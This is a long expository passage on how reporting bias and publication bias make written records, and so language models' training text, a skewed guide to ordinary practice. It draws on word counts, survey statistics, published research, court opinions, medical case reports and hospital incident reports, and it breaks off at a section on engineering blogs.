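# How what people choose to write down skews language models' judgment about ordinary practice

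## Why text is not a fair sample of the world

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and most of its information about the world comes from text that people wrote. Developers build one in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes an enormous body of writing, its *corpus*, and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. In *post-training*, developers use example answers, ratings and rewards to turn that predictor into an assistant. Post-training changes a lot about how a model answers. But most of its information about how hospitals schedule operations, or how firms store customer records, comes from pretraining, so it depends on what people chose to write down.

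In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of roughly fifteen to one. People are almost certainly not late fifteen times as often as they are on time, but they write about lateness more because it calls for an excuse or at least a story. This gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens is called *reporting bias*.

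The gap matters because people now ask models about *ordinary practice*, which is what most people or organisations in a field routinely do, whether or not anyone describes it. A user may ask whether a contract term is normal or how likely a project is to fail, or may leave a choice open, which the model fills with a *default*. Good answers need the *base rate*, which is how common an event or property is in a stated population. They also need *calibration*, which is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them happen. A forecaster who takes base rates directly from a skewed record will be miscalibrated, even if the rest of the reasoning is sound.

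A skewed corpus is a reason to suspect that a model's judgment is skewed, but it does not prove it. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, queried models about the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones overcome certain types of reporting bias from text alone. The corpus needs to be measured separately first.

### Counting what people mention

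The punctuality figures come from *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, a short 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme that gave the problem its standard examples. At the time, many researchers writing programs to extract general knowledge from text assumed that the more often a claim appeared, the more likely it was to be true of the world. Gordon and Van Durme checked that assumption against two sources. One was Google's table of n-grams, which lists how often each short run of words occurs in that trillion-word sample of the web. The other was the output of Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "a person may have eyes". Its knowledge base held 73 million distinct claims from news, books, Wikipedia and blogs.

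Body parts are a good test of whether text reflects how common things are, because nearly everyone has the same ones. Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases such as "my head" or "her liver". Eyes came up 18,455,030 times, livers 246,937 times, spleens 47,216 times and gallbladders 17,419 times. Eyes were mentioned about 390 times as often as spleens, though the two are about equally common in people.

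The better-known result concerns verbs. "Murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times in the n-gram table, and "breathed" occurs 725,034 times. Together, "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" occur just under 1.9 million times, still almost a million fewer than "murdered". "Hugged" occurs 610,040 times and "blinked" 390,692.

Text favours notable events, which may be disasters or triumphs depending on the subject. Other counts in the same paper show that text can over-report success as well as bad news. "Won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Phrases for merely taking part in a race add up to 22,512. For the Academy Awards, "won" occurs 15,098 times and "nominated for" 4,551 times. A corpus can therefore make some activities look more dangerous than they are and others look easier.

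In all of these cases, the reader relies on common sense for the true frequency. Gordon and Van Durme had an outside tally only for transport accidents, from United States government statistics for 2006. The last column below divides their count of mentions by the count of crashes.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
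| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Motorcycles crash about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled, but web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Per crash, planes get about 2,700 times as many mentions as motorcycles. This ratio is rough, because web pages also discuss foreign, old and fictional crashes, while the crash counts cover one country in one year. But it is hard to explain so large a gap by that mismatch alone.

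### Why people leave out the ordinary

The usual explanation starts with *Logic and Conversation* (1975), in which the philosopher Paul Grice treated talk as a cooperative activity with tacit rules. One of these, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compared this to helping someone repair a car. If the person needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, not two or six. Someone who reports having breathed all morning breaks the maxim by giving more information than the exchange requires.

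Grice doubted that he needed the second half of his maxim of quantity, which tells speakers not to say more than is required. Saying too much might merely waste time, and a separate maxim of relevance might already rule it out. Under either maxim, speakers leave out the obvious. His account is harder to apply to a corpus because he first hoped to ground the maxims in something like a contract between speakers, then conceded that this fits some exchanges badly, including letter writing. Most web text is more like a letter than a conversation between two people fixing a car, because the writer cannot see the reader and has to guess what the reader already knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* entry, some later critics also find the maxims too loosely worked out to explain many of the cases they should cover. Grice gives a good reason to expect omissions,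 but no way to calculate how large they will be.

Experimental evidence suggests that people omit things because nobody asked for them, not because they are hard to put into words. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) used Grice's maxims to predict that people captioning photographs would tend to omit four kinds of information: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. They then had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under three sets of instructions borrowed from existing datasets, between 2 and 12 captions in 100 stated that something was absent, and at most 2 mentioned what happened before or after. When the instructions asked for both, 52 captions mentioned an absence and 44 mentioned what happened before or after. When pushed to write longer captions,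 people mostly added more of what they already tended to mention. Captioning a photo is very different from describing how one works, but the mechanism looks general enough to apply to both.

The maxim of quantity explains why people rarely write about breathing, but not why they mention murder 2.8 million times. Gordon and Van Durme add a second force, which they regard as psychological or social rather than linguistic: some topics interest people however common or rare they are. The two forces often have the same effect, since rare events tend to be both informative and interesting. Brown hair is an exception. It is unremarkable, yet "brown hair" appears 594,997 times in the n-gram table and "red hair" 382,989 times, because people care what other people look like. Red hair is still mentioned far more often than its share of the population would predict.

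Gordon and Van Durme drew their observations together as five hypotheses:

1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of what they say. Nobody introduces a man as having two legs. People do report that a crash wrecked the car, because a crash might have done less damage.
2. The more people value something, the more likely they are to report it, even when it is no surprise. News of a forest fire covers the homes and the people, and rarely the chipmunks.
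3. Unusual facts go unmentioned if they are trivial. A scratch on the left arm may be rarer than a pregnancy, but it usually matters too little to report.
4. Reporting bias varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches, and a tabloid and a business newspaper over-report different things again.
5. Some knowledge that everyone needs in order to understand language hardly ever gets stated at all, such as the fact that an object cannot be in two places at once. People are born with it or learn it from physical experience before they can talk.

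They supported these hypotheses with examples but did not test them. The first two also conflict when something is both expected and valued, and the paper does not establish which should prevail. For example, a surgeon expects a routine operation to go well, and the patient cares a great deal that it does. Whether that success gets written down probably depends on who is writing and where, which is the fourth hypothesis. Theory can therefore suggest which way text about ordinary practice in a particular field is skewed, but someone still has to count to find out.

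*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that text under-represents likely events and over-represents unlikely ones, while impossible events are nearly absent. If that is right, a corpus shows fairly well which events are possible but is a poor guide to how often they happen. The paper also cites research on people who were blind throughout the years when others learn colours by sight.

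Blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals fit the patchy colour information in what sighted people say, so the problem is not limited to machines.

### What a word count leaves out

Raw counts are weak evidence about any single activity because verbs have more than one use and events have more than one name. People breathe sighs of relief, and a bad singer can murder a song. A story in which someone "took a deep breath" adds nothing to the count for "breathed". In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) searched the same n-gram table for the verbs that follow "person is" and compared the results with rough real-world estimates. A person takes some 660 million breaths in a lifetime, and about one American death in 229 is a murder. In the text, being murdered was still more frequent than breathing, but the ratio rose from about four with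 the earlier pattern to more than eight.

Kamath and colleagues show that keyword counts can greatly overstate how often captions describe something. They searched caption collections for words that signal content such as spatial relations or counting, then read 100 hits of each kind by hand, since a search for "right of" also returns "right of way". In LAION, a huge set of captions from the web, counting words appeared in 8.8% of captions, but they estimated that only 1.7% of captions counted something visible in the picture. In COCO, a smaller set written by paid annotators, the figure for spatial relations was 3.7% both before and after the check. Because the error depends on the topic and the collection, no single discount factor can correct raw keyword counts.

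Repetition also distorts the sample. Song lyrics recur all over the web, and a much-copied news story counts once for every copy. Gordon and Van Durme also report that Knext derived the claim that lies may be true from the film title *True Lies*. Even their main comparison depends on the method. Breathing outnumbers murder by 41,215 to 16,890 among Knext's claims, partly because the program discards any murder without a victim in the sentence. A count of explicit statements also misses what writers take for granted. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two, so Gordon and Van Durme proposed mining such sentences for unstated knowledge.

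The largest gap is the lack of real-world frequencies to compare with the counts from text. Gordon and Van Durme acknowledge that a full model of reporting bias would require these frequencies for everything one might want to learn from text. They had them for crashes, but nobody has them for lateness. Their counts establish that reporting bias exists and can be enormous, but not how large it is in any given field.

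### The selection formula

Statisticians have a simple way to write down what selective recording does to a sample. Let p(x) be the share of cases in the world that are of kind x. Let r(x) be the *reporting rate*, the share of cases of that kind that end up described in text. Then the share of kind x among the written accounts is

q(x) = p(x) r(x) / Σ p(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all kinds y. The denominator is just the average reporting rate across all cases. A kind of case gains ground in text if its own reporting rate is above that average, and loses ground if it is below.

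This is a special case of what Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, calls a weighted distribution, an idea he traced to R. A. Fisher's 1934 work. One of Rao's examples is skulls from ancient graves. Archaeologists can measure a skull's capacity only if it is intact, and small skulls seem to survive burial better than large ones. In at least two collections, the average capacity of the unbroken skulls was smaller than the estimated average for the broken ones. Anyone who averages only the intact skulls will therefore underestimate the average capacity in the original population, and can't detect the error from those skulls alone. Pyne (2020), in *On Weighted Distributions and Applications*, lists the "file drawer" of unpublished studies among the other applications of weighted distributions.

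An invented example shows how strong the effect can be, even with unremarkable numbers. Suppose a field completes 1,000 projects, of which 900 are routine successes, 80 are failures, and 20 are novel. People write up 1% of the routine successes, 20% of the failures, and half of the novel projects.

| Kind of project | Projects | Reporting rate | Accounts | Share of projects | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
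| Routine success | 900 | 1% | 9 | 90% | 25.7% |
| Failure | 80 | 20% | 16 | 8% | 45.7% |
| Novel | 20 | 50% | 10 | 2% | 28.6% |

The corpus now holds 35 accounts. Routine successes make up 90% of the projects but only about a quarter of the accounts, and failure has become the most common story. Nobody lied or exaggerated, and every account may be accurate in all its details, so fact-checking the corpus would not reduce the skew.

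The reporting rates affect each kind's share of the corpus only through their relative sizes. If everyone in the field wrote up twice as many cases, the rates would be 2%, 40% and 100% and the corpus would hold 70 accounts, but the shares would be the same. The ratio of failures to routine successes in text equals their ratio in the world multiplied by the ratio of their reporting rates. Here the world has 80 failures to 900 routine successes, or about 1 to 11. People are twenty times as likely to write up a failure, so the text has 16 failures to 9 routine successes.

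A single plane crash can generate thousands of articles, so when we count mentions rather than cases, r(x) has to stand for the average number of mentions per case, which can be far above one. The formula still works because Rao allows any non-negative weight. However, it can't correct for a reporting rate of zero. Rao's example is families in which both parents carry the gene for albinism but no child has the condition. Such families look like any others, so a researcher who finds carriers through their children never records them. Someone who knows that people write up 1% of cases can scale the accounts back up, but this is impossible when there are no accounts.

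### Why more text of the same kind does not help

Suppose the invented field completes a million projects instead of a thousand, with the same habits. The corpus grows from 35 accounts to 35,000, and routine successes still make up 25.7% of them. That figure now looks more precise, because its standard margin of error shrinks from about 14 percentage points to about half a point, but the true value is still 90%.

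A large survey can be less accurate than a small one if its respondents don't represent the population. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts of doses. The largest, which recruited through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week and by May 2021 overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. The paper estimates that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (Meng, 2018) had already found that a much larger set of survey data on the 2016 US presidential election was only as accurate as about 400 random responses, and warned that more data of this kind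 makes people more confident in wrong conclusions.

Bradley and colleagues use a formula of Meng's that makes the reason plain. The error of a sample average is the product of three things:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between a case's value and whether it gets recorded, N is the number of cases in the population, n is the number recorded, and σ is the spread of the values. The middle term depends only on the fraction of cases that people record. In the invented field, the correlation between being a routine success and getting written up is about −0.41, the middle term is 5.25 and the spread is 0.3. This gives an error of −0.64, the 64-point gap between the true 90% and the 25.7% in the accounts. If there were a thousand times as many projects and accounts, all three terms would stay the same. Measured by average squared error, the 35 accounts give a worse estimate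 of the share of routine successes than one project picked at random.

Under the formula, the error could shrink in two ways. If people recorded nearly every case, the middle term would approach zero and so would the error, but no field writes up nearly all of its routine work. The correlation could also fall, but that would require text from people who have a different reason to write.

Kamath and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models trained on captions. They tested versions of OpenCLIP, a family of models that match images to text, with training sets from 80 million to 2 billion captions. More data and larger models did not improve performance on questions about spatial relations or about before and after, and barely improved it on negation. Performance on counting did improve, though slowly, and captions mention numbers more often. Some models with undisclosed training data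 scored above 95% on the spatial questions, so this kind of system can learn the skill, but outsiders cannot tell what data produced it. Adding captions translated from other languages made the OpenCLIP model worse on three of the four skills. Kamath and colleagues take this to mean that speakers of every language leave out the same things.

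## Which research results get published

For most kinds of work, nobody keeps a list of the cases that went undescribed. Research is a partial exception, because some funders and registries record studies when they begin, and others can check later which ones were published. This makes research the field where selective writing is easiest to measure. The main form is *publication bias*, in which studies that show an effect are published more often than studies with a *null result*, meaning no detectable effect. An effect usually counts as detectable if it is *statistically significant*, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a result at least as far from zero less than 5% of the time. Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that language models inherit this bias, but does not test the claim.

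### Following experiments from the start

The easiest way to look for publication bias is to count papers with positive results. Lee cites a count by Daniele Fanelli of more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007, in which the positive share passed 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. A share that high could mean that researchers leave out their null results, or that they are good at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be true. In the selection formula, a count of papers gives only q(x), the share in print, so it can't separate the share in the world from the reporting rate.

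Someone who starts from a complete list of studies can measure all three. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits did this in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), using TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults for researchers chosen by competition. They took all 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012, searched for the resulting papers, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. They could use 221 of the experiments. They called the results strong if the tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if all or most were unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

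| Outcome | Null results (48 studies) | Mixed results (82) | Strong results (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Written up, not published | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Published | 21% | 49% | 62% |

Strong results were about three times as likely as null results to be published. Null results came from 22% of the experiments but only 9% of the published ones.

Poor quality is unlikely to explain the missing studies. Reviewers had approved every proposal, the same survey firm ran nearly all the experiments, and TESS required samples large enough to have a good chance of finding an effect. Other ways of studying publication bias lack these safeguards. Franco and colleagues point out that researchers who compare journal articles with dissertations or conference papers may confuse weak results with weak research. Researchers who use only published studies have to assume what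 the missing ones look like.

TESS experiments are not typical of social science, and Franco and colleagues relied on researchers' own descriptions of which results were significant. They argue that the bias is unlikely to be milder elsewhere, because researchers who worked to win a TESS grant have more reason than most to publish whatever they find.

### Where null results drop out

Most of the loss in TESS happened before papers were submitted to journals. Among the experiments that were written up, 59% of those with null results and 64% of those with strong results were published, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that editors are neutral, because only 17 null experiments were written up, and they may have been the most interesting ones. But *Knowledge Production Processes*, by Moniz, Druckman and Freese, found the same pattern in TESS about a decade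 later. Significant results made scholars more likely to write up and submit a paper, but did not affect a submitted paper's chances of publication. The bias toward significant results was also substantially smaller than before.

*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) cites similar evidence from confidential journal submissions. The manuscripts already showed signs of selective analysis when authors first submitted them, and peer review did little to change the pattern.

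Journals may still be responsible for much of the loss, because authors try to predict what editors want. Franco and colleagues received 26 detailed explanations from researchers who had found null results and not written them up. Fifteen thought that such results had no chance of publication, even if they found them interesting themselves. Nine had set the paper aside for other work. The other two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of easily recruited people, while their null results from stronger samples went unpublished.

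A null result can also be published but left out of the abstract, which is often the only part of a paper that other researchers read. Briggs and colleagues used a language model to classify 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 political science journals, after checking its accuracy against answers that experts had settled. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract, 18% reported a null result, and only 1.7% reported null results alone. The share with only null results hardly changed between 2010 and 2024. It was 6.3% among *preregistered* studies, in which researchers put their plans on record beforehand. Even in the journal with the highest share, the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, it was 13%.

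Briggs and colleagues estimated how many null results political scientists should get. They assumed that three quarters of hypotheses are true, that a test has a 25% chance of detecting a true effect, and that a test of a false hypothesis comes out significant 5% of the time. Under these assumptions, 20% of tests should be significant (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05) and 80% should be null. A study with five independent tests would then find nothing significant about a third of the time (0.8⁵). They compare that third with the observed 1.7% and conclude that significant results are ten to a hundred times as likely as null ones to enter the published record.

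This is far more than the threefold difference in TESS, probably in part because Briggs and colleagues also count null results that authors leave out of their abstracts, and because TESS experiments were larger and harder to obtain than most. The threefold figure was observed directly in one programme. The larger estimate covers a whole discipline, but it depends on assumptions about tests that nobody has seen and cannot separate authors' choices from journals'.

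Null results are much easier to find inside papers. In *The significance gap*, Žanko and Culina analysed 26,547 estimates from the tables of 359 studies in leading ecology and general science journals. They found that 49.7% of the estimates were significant and 98.9% of the studies contained at least one significant estimate. The median study reported 30 estimates, and with so many, nearly every study would contain a significant one anyway. If the estimates were independent, the expected share would be 99.0%. A count of papers with at least one significant result is therefore weak evidence of how many studies are missing. In the main text, 60.1% of estimates were significant, compared with 48.5% in the supplements. Someone who reads only abstracts will see a higher share of significant results than someone who reads every table.

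### When journals commit before seeing the results

In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the research question and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so reviewers cannot reject a study for a null result and researchers have no reason to expect that they will. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers. They looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper, which avoids much of the problem of how to count papers with dozens of tests. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

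If the true rate of positive results across all psychology studies were 44%, positive studies would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as negative ones to make up 96% of the published results, because the odds of a positive result would have to rise from 44:56 to 96:4. The difference in TESS was only threefold, so unpublished studies are probably only part of the explanation. Researchers writing standard papers can also try several analyses and report the one that worked, or choose the hypothesis after seeing the data, both of which are harder to do in registered reports.

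The two groups may also have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Researchers might save registered reports for risky ideas or for findings they already doubt, in which case 44% would be too low an estimate for psychology as a whole. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias a plausible but unproven factor.

Good hypotheses alone can't explain a rate of 96%. Studies sometimes miss real effects, so even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a common target, only 80% of the results would be positive. Most studies fall well short of that target. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) examined 16 collections of research results and estimated that 12% to 33% of studies, depending on the collection, had at least an 80% chance of reaching significance.

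Preregistration without a promise of publication has had mixed results. Briggs and colleagues found that preregistered articles in political science report null results more often, but researchers who preregister may differ from those who do not. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. This suggests that the journal's early commitment to publish matters more than the written plan, though registered reports also put the plan through peer review.

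### How selection inflates effects

Missing null results also make effects look larger than they are. Suppose a training course raises scores by 2 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10. Many teams evaluate the course, each comparing 50 people who take it with 50 who do not. Their estimates scatter around 2 points with a standard error of 2. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 3.92 points (1.96 standard errors) from zero, so a team that estimates the effect at exactly 2 points, the true value, has a null result. About 17% of the teams get a significant result, and their estimates average 4.9 points, nearly two and a half times the true effect.

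Larger studies reduce the problem, as the table shows for the same course.

| People per study | Standard error | Share of studies with a significant result | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | 17% | 4.9 points |
| 400 | 1 point | 52% | 2.8 points |
| 1,600 | 0.5 points | 98% | 2.0 points |

Even an imperfect filter causes an error. If the 100-person studies were published at roughly the TESS rates, 62% for significant results and 21% for the rest, the average published estimate would be about 2.7 points, still more than a third too high. A review that averaged these papers would repeat the error with more confidence, for the same reason that the huge vaccination survey was so misleading.

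A biased literature can still be informative. In this example, about 99% of the significant estimates have the right sign, so readers would learn that the course helps. But if one of these teams repeated its study exactly, it would have only a 17% chance of another significant result. An outsider who saw the repeat fail might wrongly conclude that the original finding was false.

Van Zwet and colleagues analyzed 16 collections covering about 180,000 studies in medicine, economics, psychology, ecology and other fields. They used each result's distance from zero, measured in standard errors, to estimate how strong the underlying effects were, and adjusted for publication bias. They estimated that significant results had the right sign 96% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the collection, but that an exact repeat would be significant in the same direction only 58% to 78% of the time.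 A low replication rate is therefore compatible with a literature that mostly gets the direction of effects right.

Van Zwet and colleagues base their optimism on estimates that include a statistical correction for selection, and they do not extend those estimates to studies with a doubtful design or analysis. Getting the direction of an effect right is also not enough for many practical decisions. Someone deciding whether to pay for the course needs to know whether it adds 2 points or 5.

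### Machine learning's own literature

Machine learning papers often report a score, such as accuracy or speed, instead of a significance test, but the same kind of selection can occur. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, studied programs that diagnose brain disorders. The reported accuracy tends to fall as datasets grow, although more data should make a program better or at least no worse. Their explanation is that small datasets give noisier scores and teams publish the high ones. Teams may also tune their programs to the test data, which inflates scores most when there are few patients.

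Saidi and colleagues built a statistical model to correct for both problems. It predicted that accuracy in detecting autism from brain scans would level off at about 87%, with a plausible range of 80% to 93%. A study with 1,026 participants reported only 75%, so even the corrected figure may have been too optimistic.

The most detailed evidence comes from a narrow area, the use of machine learning to solve the equations that describe moving fluids. Engineers already have standard programs for solving these equations, and machine learning is meant to get a good enough answer faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article that compared the speed of the two approaches and found 82. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning did better, and four claimed that it did worse.

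They then checked whether those 76 comparisons were fair by two rules. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, since a standard program also runs faster when it can be less precise. The *baseline*, the standard method used for comparison, must also be efficient. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method did better in seven. In one case, a method claimed to be 12 times faster turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower.

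In the invented field of 1,000 projects, the selection was skewed but every account was accurate. Here many of the individual claims are misleading as well. Checking them would help, but it would not reveal the failures that nobody reported.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs of such omissions. In a random sample of articles from the field, 232 abstracts mentioned good or bad experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of selective reporting, but not proof. They did not examine machine learning outside this field.

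McGreivy and Hakim tested this more directly with the physics-informed neural network, a popular technique that specialists know to be much slower than standard programs at solving these equations. In a random sample of 60 articles that used it, five abstracts (8%) compared its speed with that of standard programs. Of the 76 articles that claimed an advantage for machine learning, 61 (80%) made a speed comparison in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim treat this contrast as a natural experiment, but it exaggerates the difference, because an article had to compare speeds somewhere to be among the 76, while the 60 were chosen without that requirement. Only seven of the 60 gave the relative speed anywhere in the text, so someone who learned about the technique from these articles would rarely find out how slow it is.

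## What practitioners write about designs that are new, that fail and that simply work

Lawyers, doctors, engineers and founders also write about their work, but rarely for the same reasons as researchers, and the skew depends on the reason. A doctor writes up a case that colleagues would find instructive, while a nurse files an incident report because something went wrong. In most professional writing, novel or difficult cases take up a larger share of the text than of the work. Failures are overrepresented in some genres and underrepresented in others. Routine successes are underrepresented nearly everywhere except in manuals and computer code.

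Courts and some hospitals keep lists of all their cases, so researchers can compare the written record with the full list. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for engineering blogs and founders' accounts, so the evidence for this is weaker there.

### Court decisions

US federal courts record every case filed, but judges publish opinions in only some. In *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), Siegelman and Donohue examined 4,310 employment discrimination cases filed between 1972 and 1986 in the federal district that includes Chicago. They counted an opinion as published if it appeared anywhere in LEXIS, a large legal database. Even by that generous standard, only about 20% of the cases had a published opinion. They then compared the court files of 114 cases that had one with those of 105 that did not.

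| | No published opinion | Published opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 68% | 35% |
| Went to trial | 4% | 23% |
| Class action | 1.9% | 13.1% |
| Appealed | 1.9% | 20.1% |
| Average thickness of the file | 2.0 inches | 5.2 inches |
| Average award per plaintiff | $12,375 | $47,907 |

Applying the selection formula to these figures gives rough estimates that 60% of the cases that went to trial produced a published opinion, compared with 11% of those that settled. The trial estimate is uncertain because only four of the unpublished cases in the sample reached trial. The award figures are also uncertain because they come from fewer than 20 cases in each group. The difference in settlements is much more reliable.

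A 1984 model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein explains why the cases that reach trial are unusual. If both sides expect a court to award $50,000 and a trial would cost each of them $20,000, the plaintiff would end up with $30,000 and the defendant would pay $70,000, so any settlement between those two figures is better for both. They will go to trial only if the plaintiff expects an award at least $40,000 higher than the defendant does. People are most likely to disagree by that much when the outcome is uncertain, so clear-cut disputes tend to settle without a written court opinion.

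If both sides have equal stakes, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, however strong or weak the typical complaint is. In employment discrimination trials they win perhaps 20%. The model can account for this if employers have more at stake, for example because one finding of discrimination invites further claims. But it also implies that disputes with equal stakes should be more common in published cases than in unpublished ones. Siegelman and Donohue consider the stakes in firings roughly equal, yet firings featured in 62% of the published cases and 75% of the unpublished ones.

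Judges also choose which cases to write about, and new law seems to attract them. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act was fairly new and still developing at the time, while a later law had largely replaced the Equal Pay Act. Among the cases without a published opinion, six raised an age claim and seven raised an equal pay claim. Among the cases with a published opinion, 28 raised an age claim and one raised an equal pay claim. Someone who knew only the published opinions would think that equal pay claims had almost disappeared. But Siegelman and Donohue also cite interviews in which lawyers judged whether their cases raised broader legal issues, and those judgments did not predict publication. Complexity and money may therefore matter more than novelty.

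All of these disputes became lawsuits, but most disagreements never reach a court, and a contract term that causes no disagreement doesn't appear in case law. Published opinions are therefore a poor guide to which terms are normal, even when they describe the disputed term in detail. *Mapping the Iceberg* (2020) repeats the warning about relying on federal district courts' published opinions, but adds that electronic access to other court documents now allows more precise research.

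### Medical case reports

A case report is a short article about one patient or a few, and journal editors want unusual ones. The criteria in *WJES and case reports/case series*, written for an emergency surgery journal, include first descriptions of a disease or procedure, conditions with few earlier reports, dangerous side effects and treatments that failed. A well-documented case can also qualify for its teaching value. According to *Writing case reports for ecancer*, most editors would hesitate even over a case described as "only the 46th such reported case in the world" unless it had a clear message. An ordinary patient who recovers after the usual treatment is unlikely to appear in a case report.

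Few failures get into print, though editors may welcome them. *The clinical case report*, a review of the genre, cites a study of *The Lancet* in which only 5% of case reports described a treatment failure. In another study, 99.1% of 435 dental case reports had a positive outcome. Like a count of positive research papers, these figures don't show how often the treatments failed in patients nobody wrote about.

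Doctors do have that information for people whose hearts stop because of extreme cold. Hospitals can save some of them with a machine that warms their blood outside the body and pumps it back. Grin, Rousson and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothermia Outcome Prediction after Extracorporeal Life Support for Hypothermic Cardiac Arrest Patients*, found 70 such patients in case reports, of whom 62 (89%) survived. In two earlier studies that included consecutive patients regardless of outcome, 37% and 42% survived. Bjertnæs, Hindberg and colleagues (2021), in *Rewarming From Hypothermic Cardiac Arrest Applying Extracorporeal Life Support*, also found a survival rate of 37%, among 464 patients in 23 observational studies. They also surveyed 80 case reports but left them out of the calculation.

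The patients in case reports had better prospects than most, but not nearly good enough to explain their survival rate of 89%. Grin and colleagues estimated each patient's chance of survival with the HOPE score, which uses six facts available on arrival at hospital, including age, body temperature and the length of resuscitation. The estimates for the 70 patients averaged 54%.

Judging by survival in the two consecutive groups, survivors were roughly 11 to 13 times as likely as patients who died to end up in a case report. If the reported patients' true chance of survival averaged 54%, the ratio falls to about 7. Both estimates are well above the threefold difference between strong and null results in the TESS experiments.

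The case reports still preserved much of the ranking among patients. In a random pair of one survivor and one non-survivor from the 70, the survivor has the higher HOPE score about 78% of the time, compared with 82.5% in an earlier group of consecutive patients. The 78% estimate is imprecise because only eight of the 70 died, but it suggests that someone could learn from case reports which patients have better chances while badly overestimating every patient's chances.

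### Incident reports and post-mortems

An incident database leaves out uneventful work by design. Every entry describes something that went wrong or nearly did, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from the entries alone. The database is also missing some failures.

Investigators at the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) asked hospitals whether their own systems had recorded patient harm that an earlier review had identified. The patients were on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The resulting 2025 report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, states its main finding in its title. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events. Their systems had missed 49% of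 the events, and for another 16% the investigators could not tell.

In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. In another 18%, the hospital did not normally record that kind of event. HHS OIG attributes many of these omissions to narrow definitions of harm. So people tend to leave out ordinary failures too, because staff are less likely to report a bad outcome they see as a normal part of treatment.

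Even fewer cases reach outside authorities. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report only 15 of the 94 harm events they had captured, and the hospitals reported 5 of those 15.

Better reporting can also make a field look more dangerous. In 2012 HHS OIG found that hospitals' reporting systems missed 86% of harm events. If harm had stayed the same, the later systems would hold at least two and a half times as many events, and someone who counted entries would conclude that hospitals had become much less safe.

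Software companies publish *post-mortems*, which explain what caused an outage and how engineers fixed it. These resemble incident reports, except that the company usually decides which ones to make public. Nobody seems to have compared published post-mortems with a complete list of outages, so there is no estimate of how many outages are missing or which kinds. Post-mortems also leave out normal operation, since nobody has a reason to write one about a service that ran all week without trouble.

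### Engineering blogs and conference talks

Engineers write blog posts and give talks to share what they have learned, and their employers often hope these will impress customers and recruits. Both motives favour large, new or surprising projects. The debate over microservices is a good place to look for this effect. A *microservices* design splits a system into many small programs that communicate over a network. The alternative is a *monolith*, a single program that does everything.

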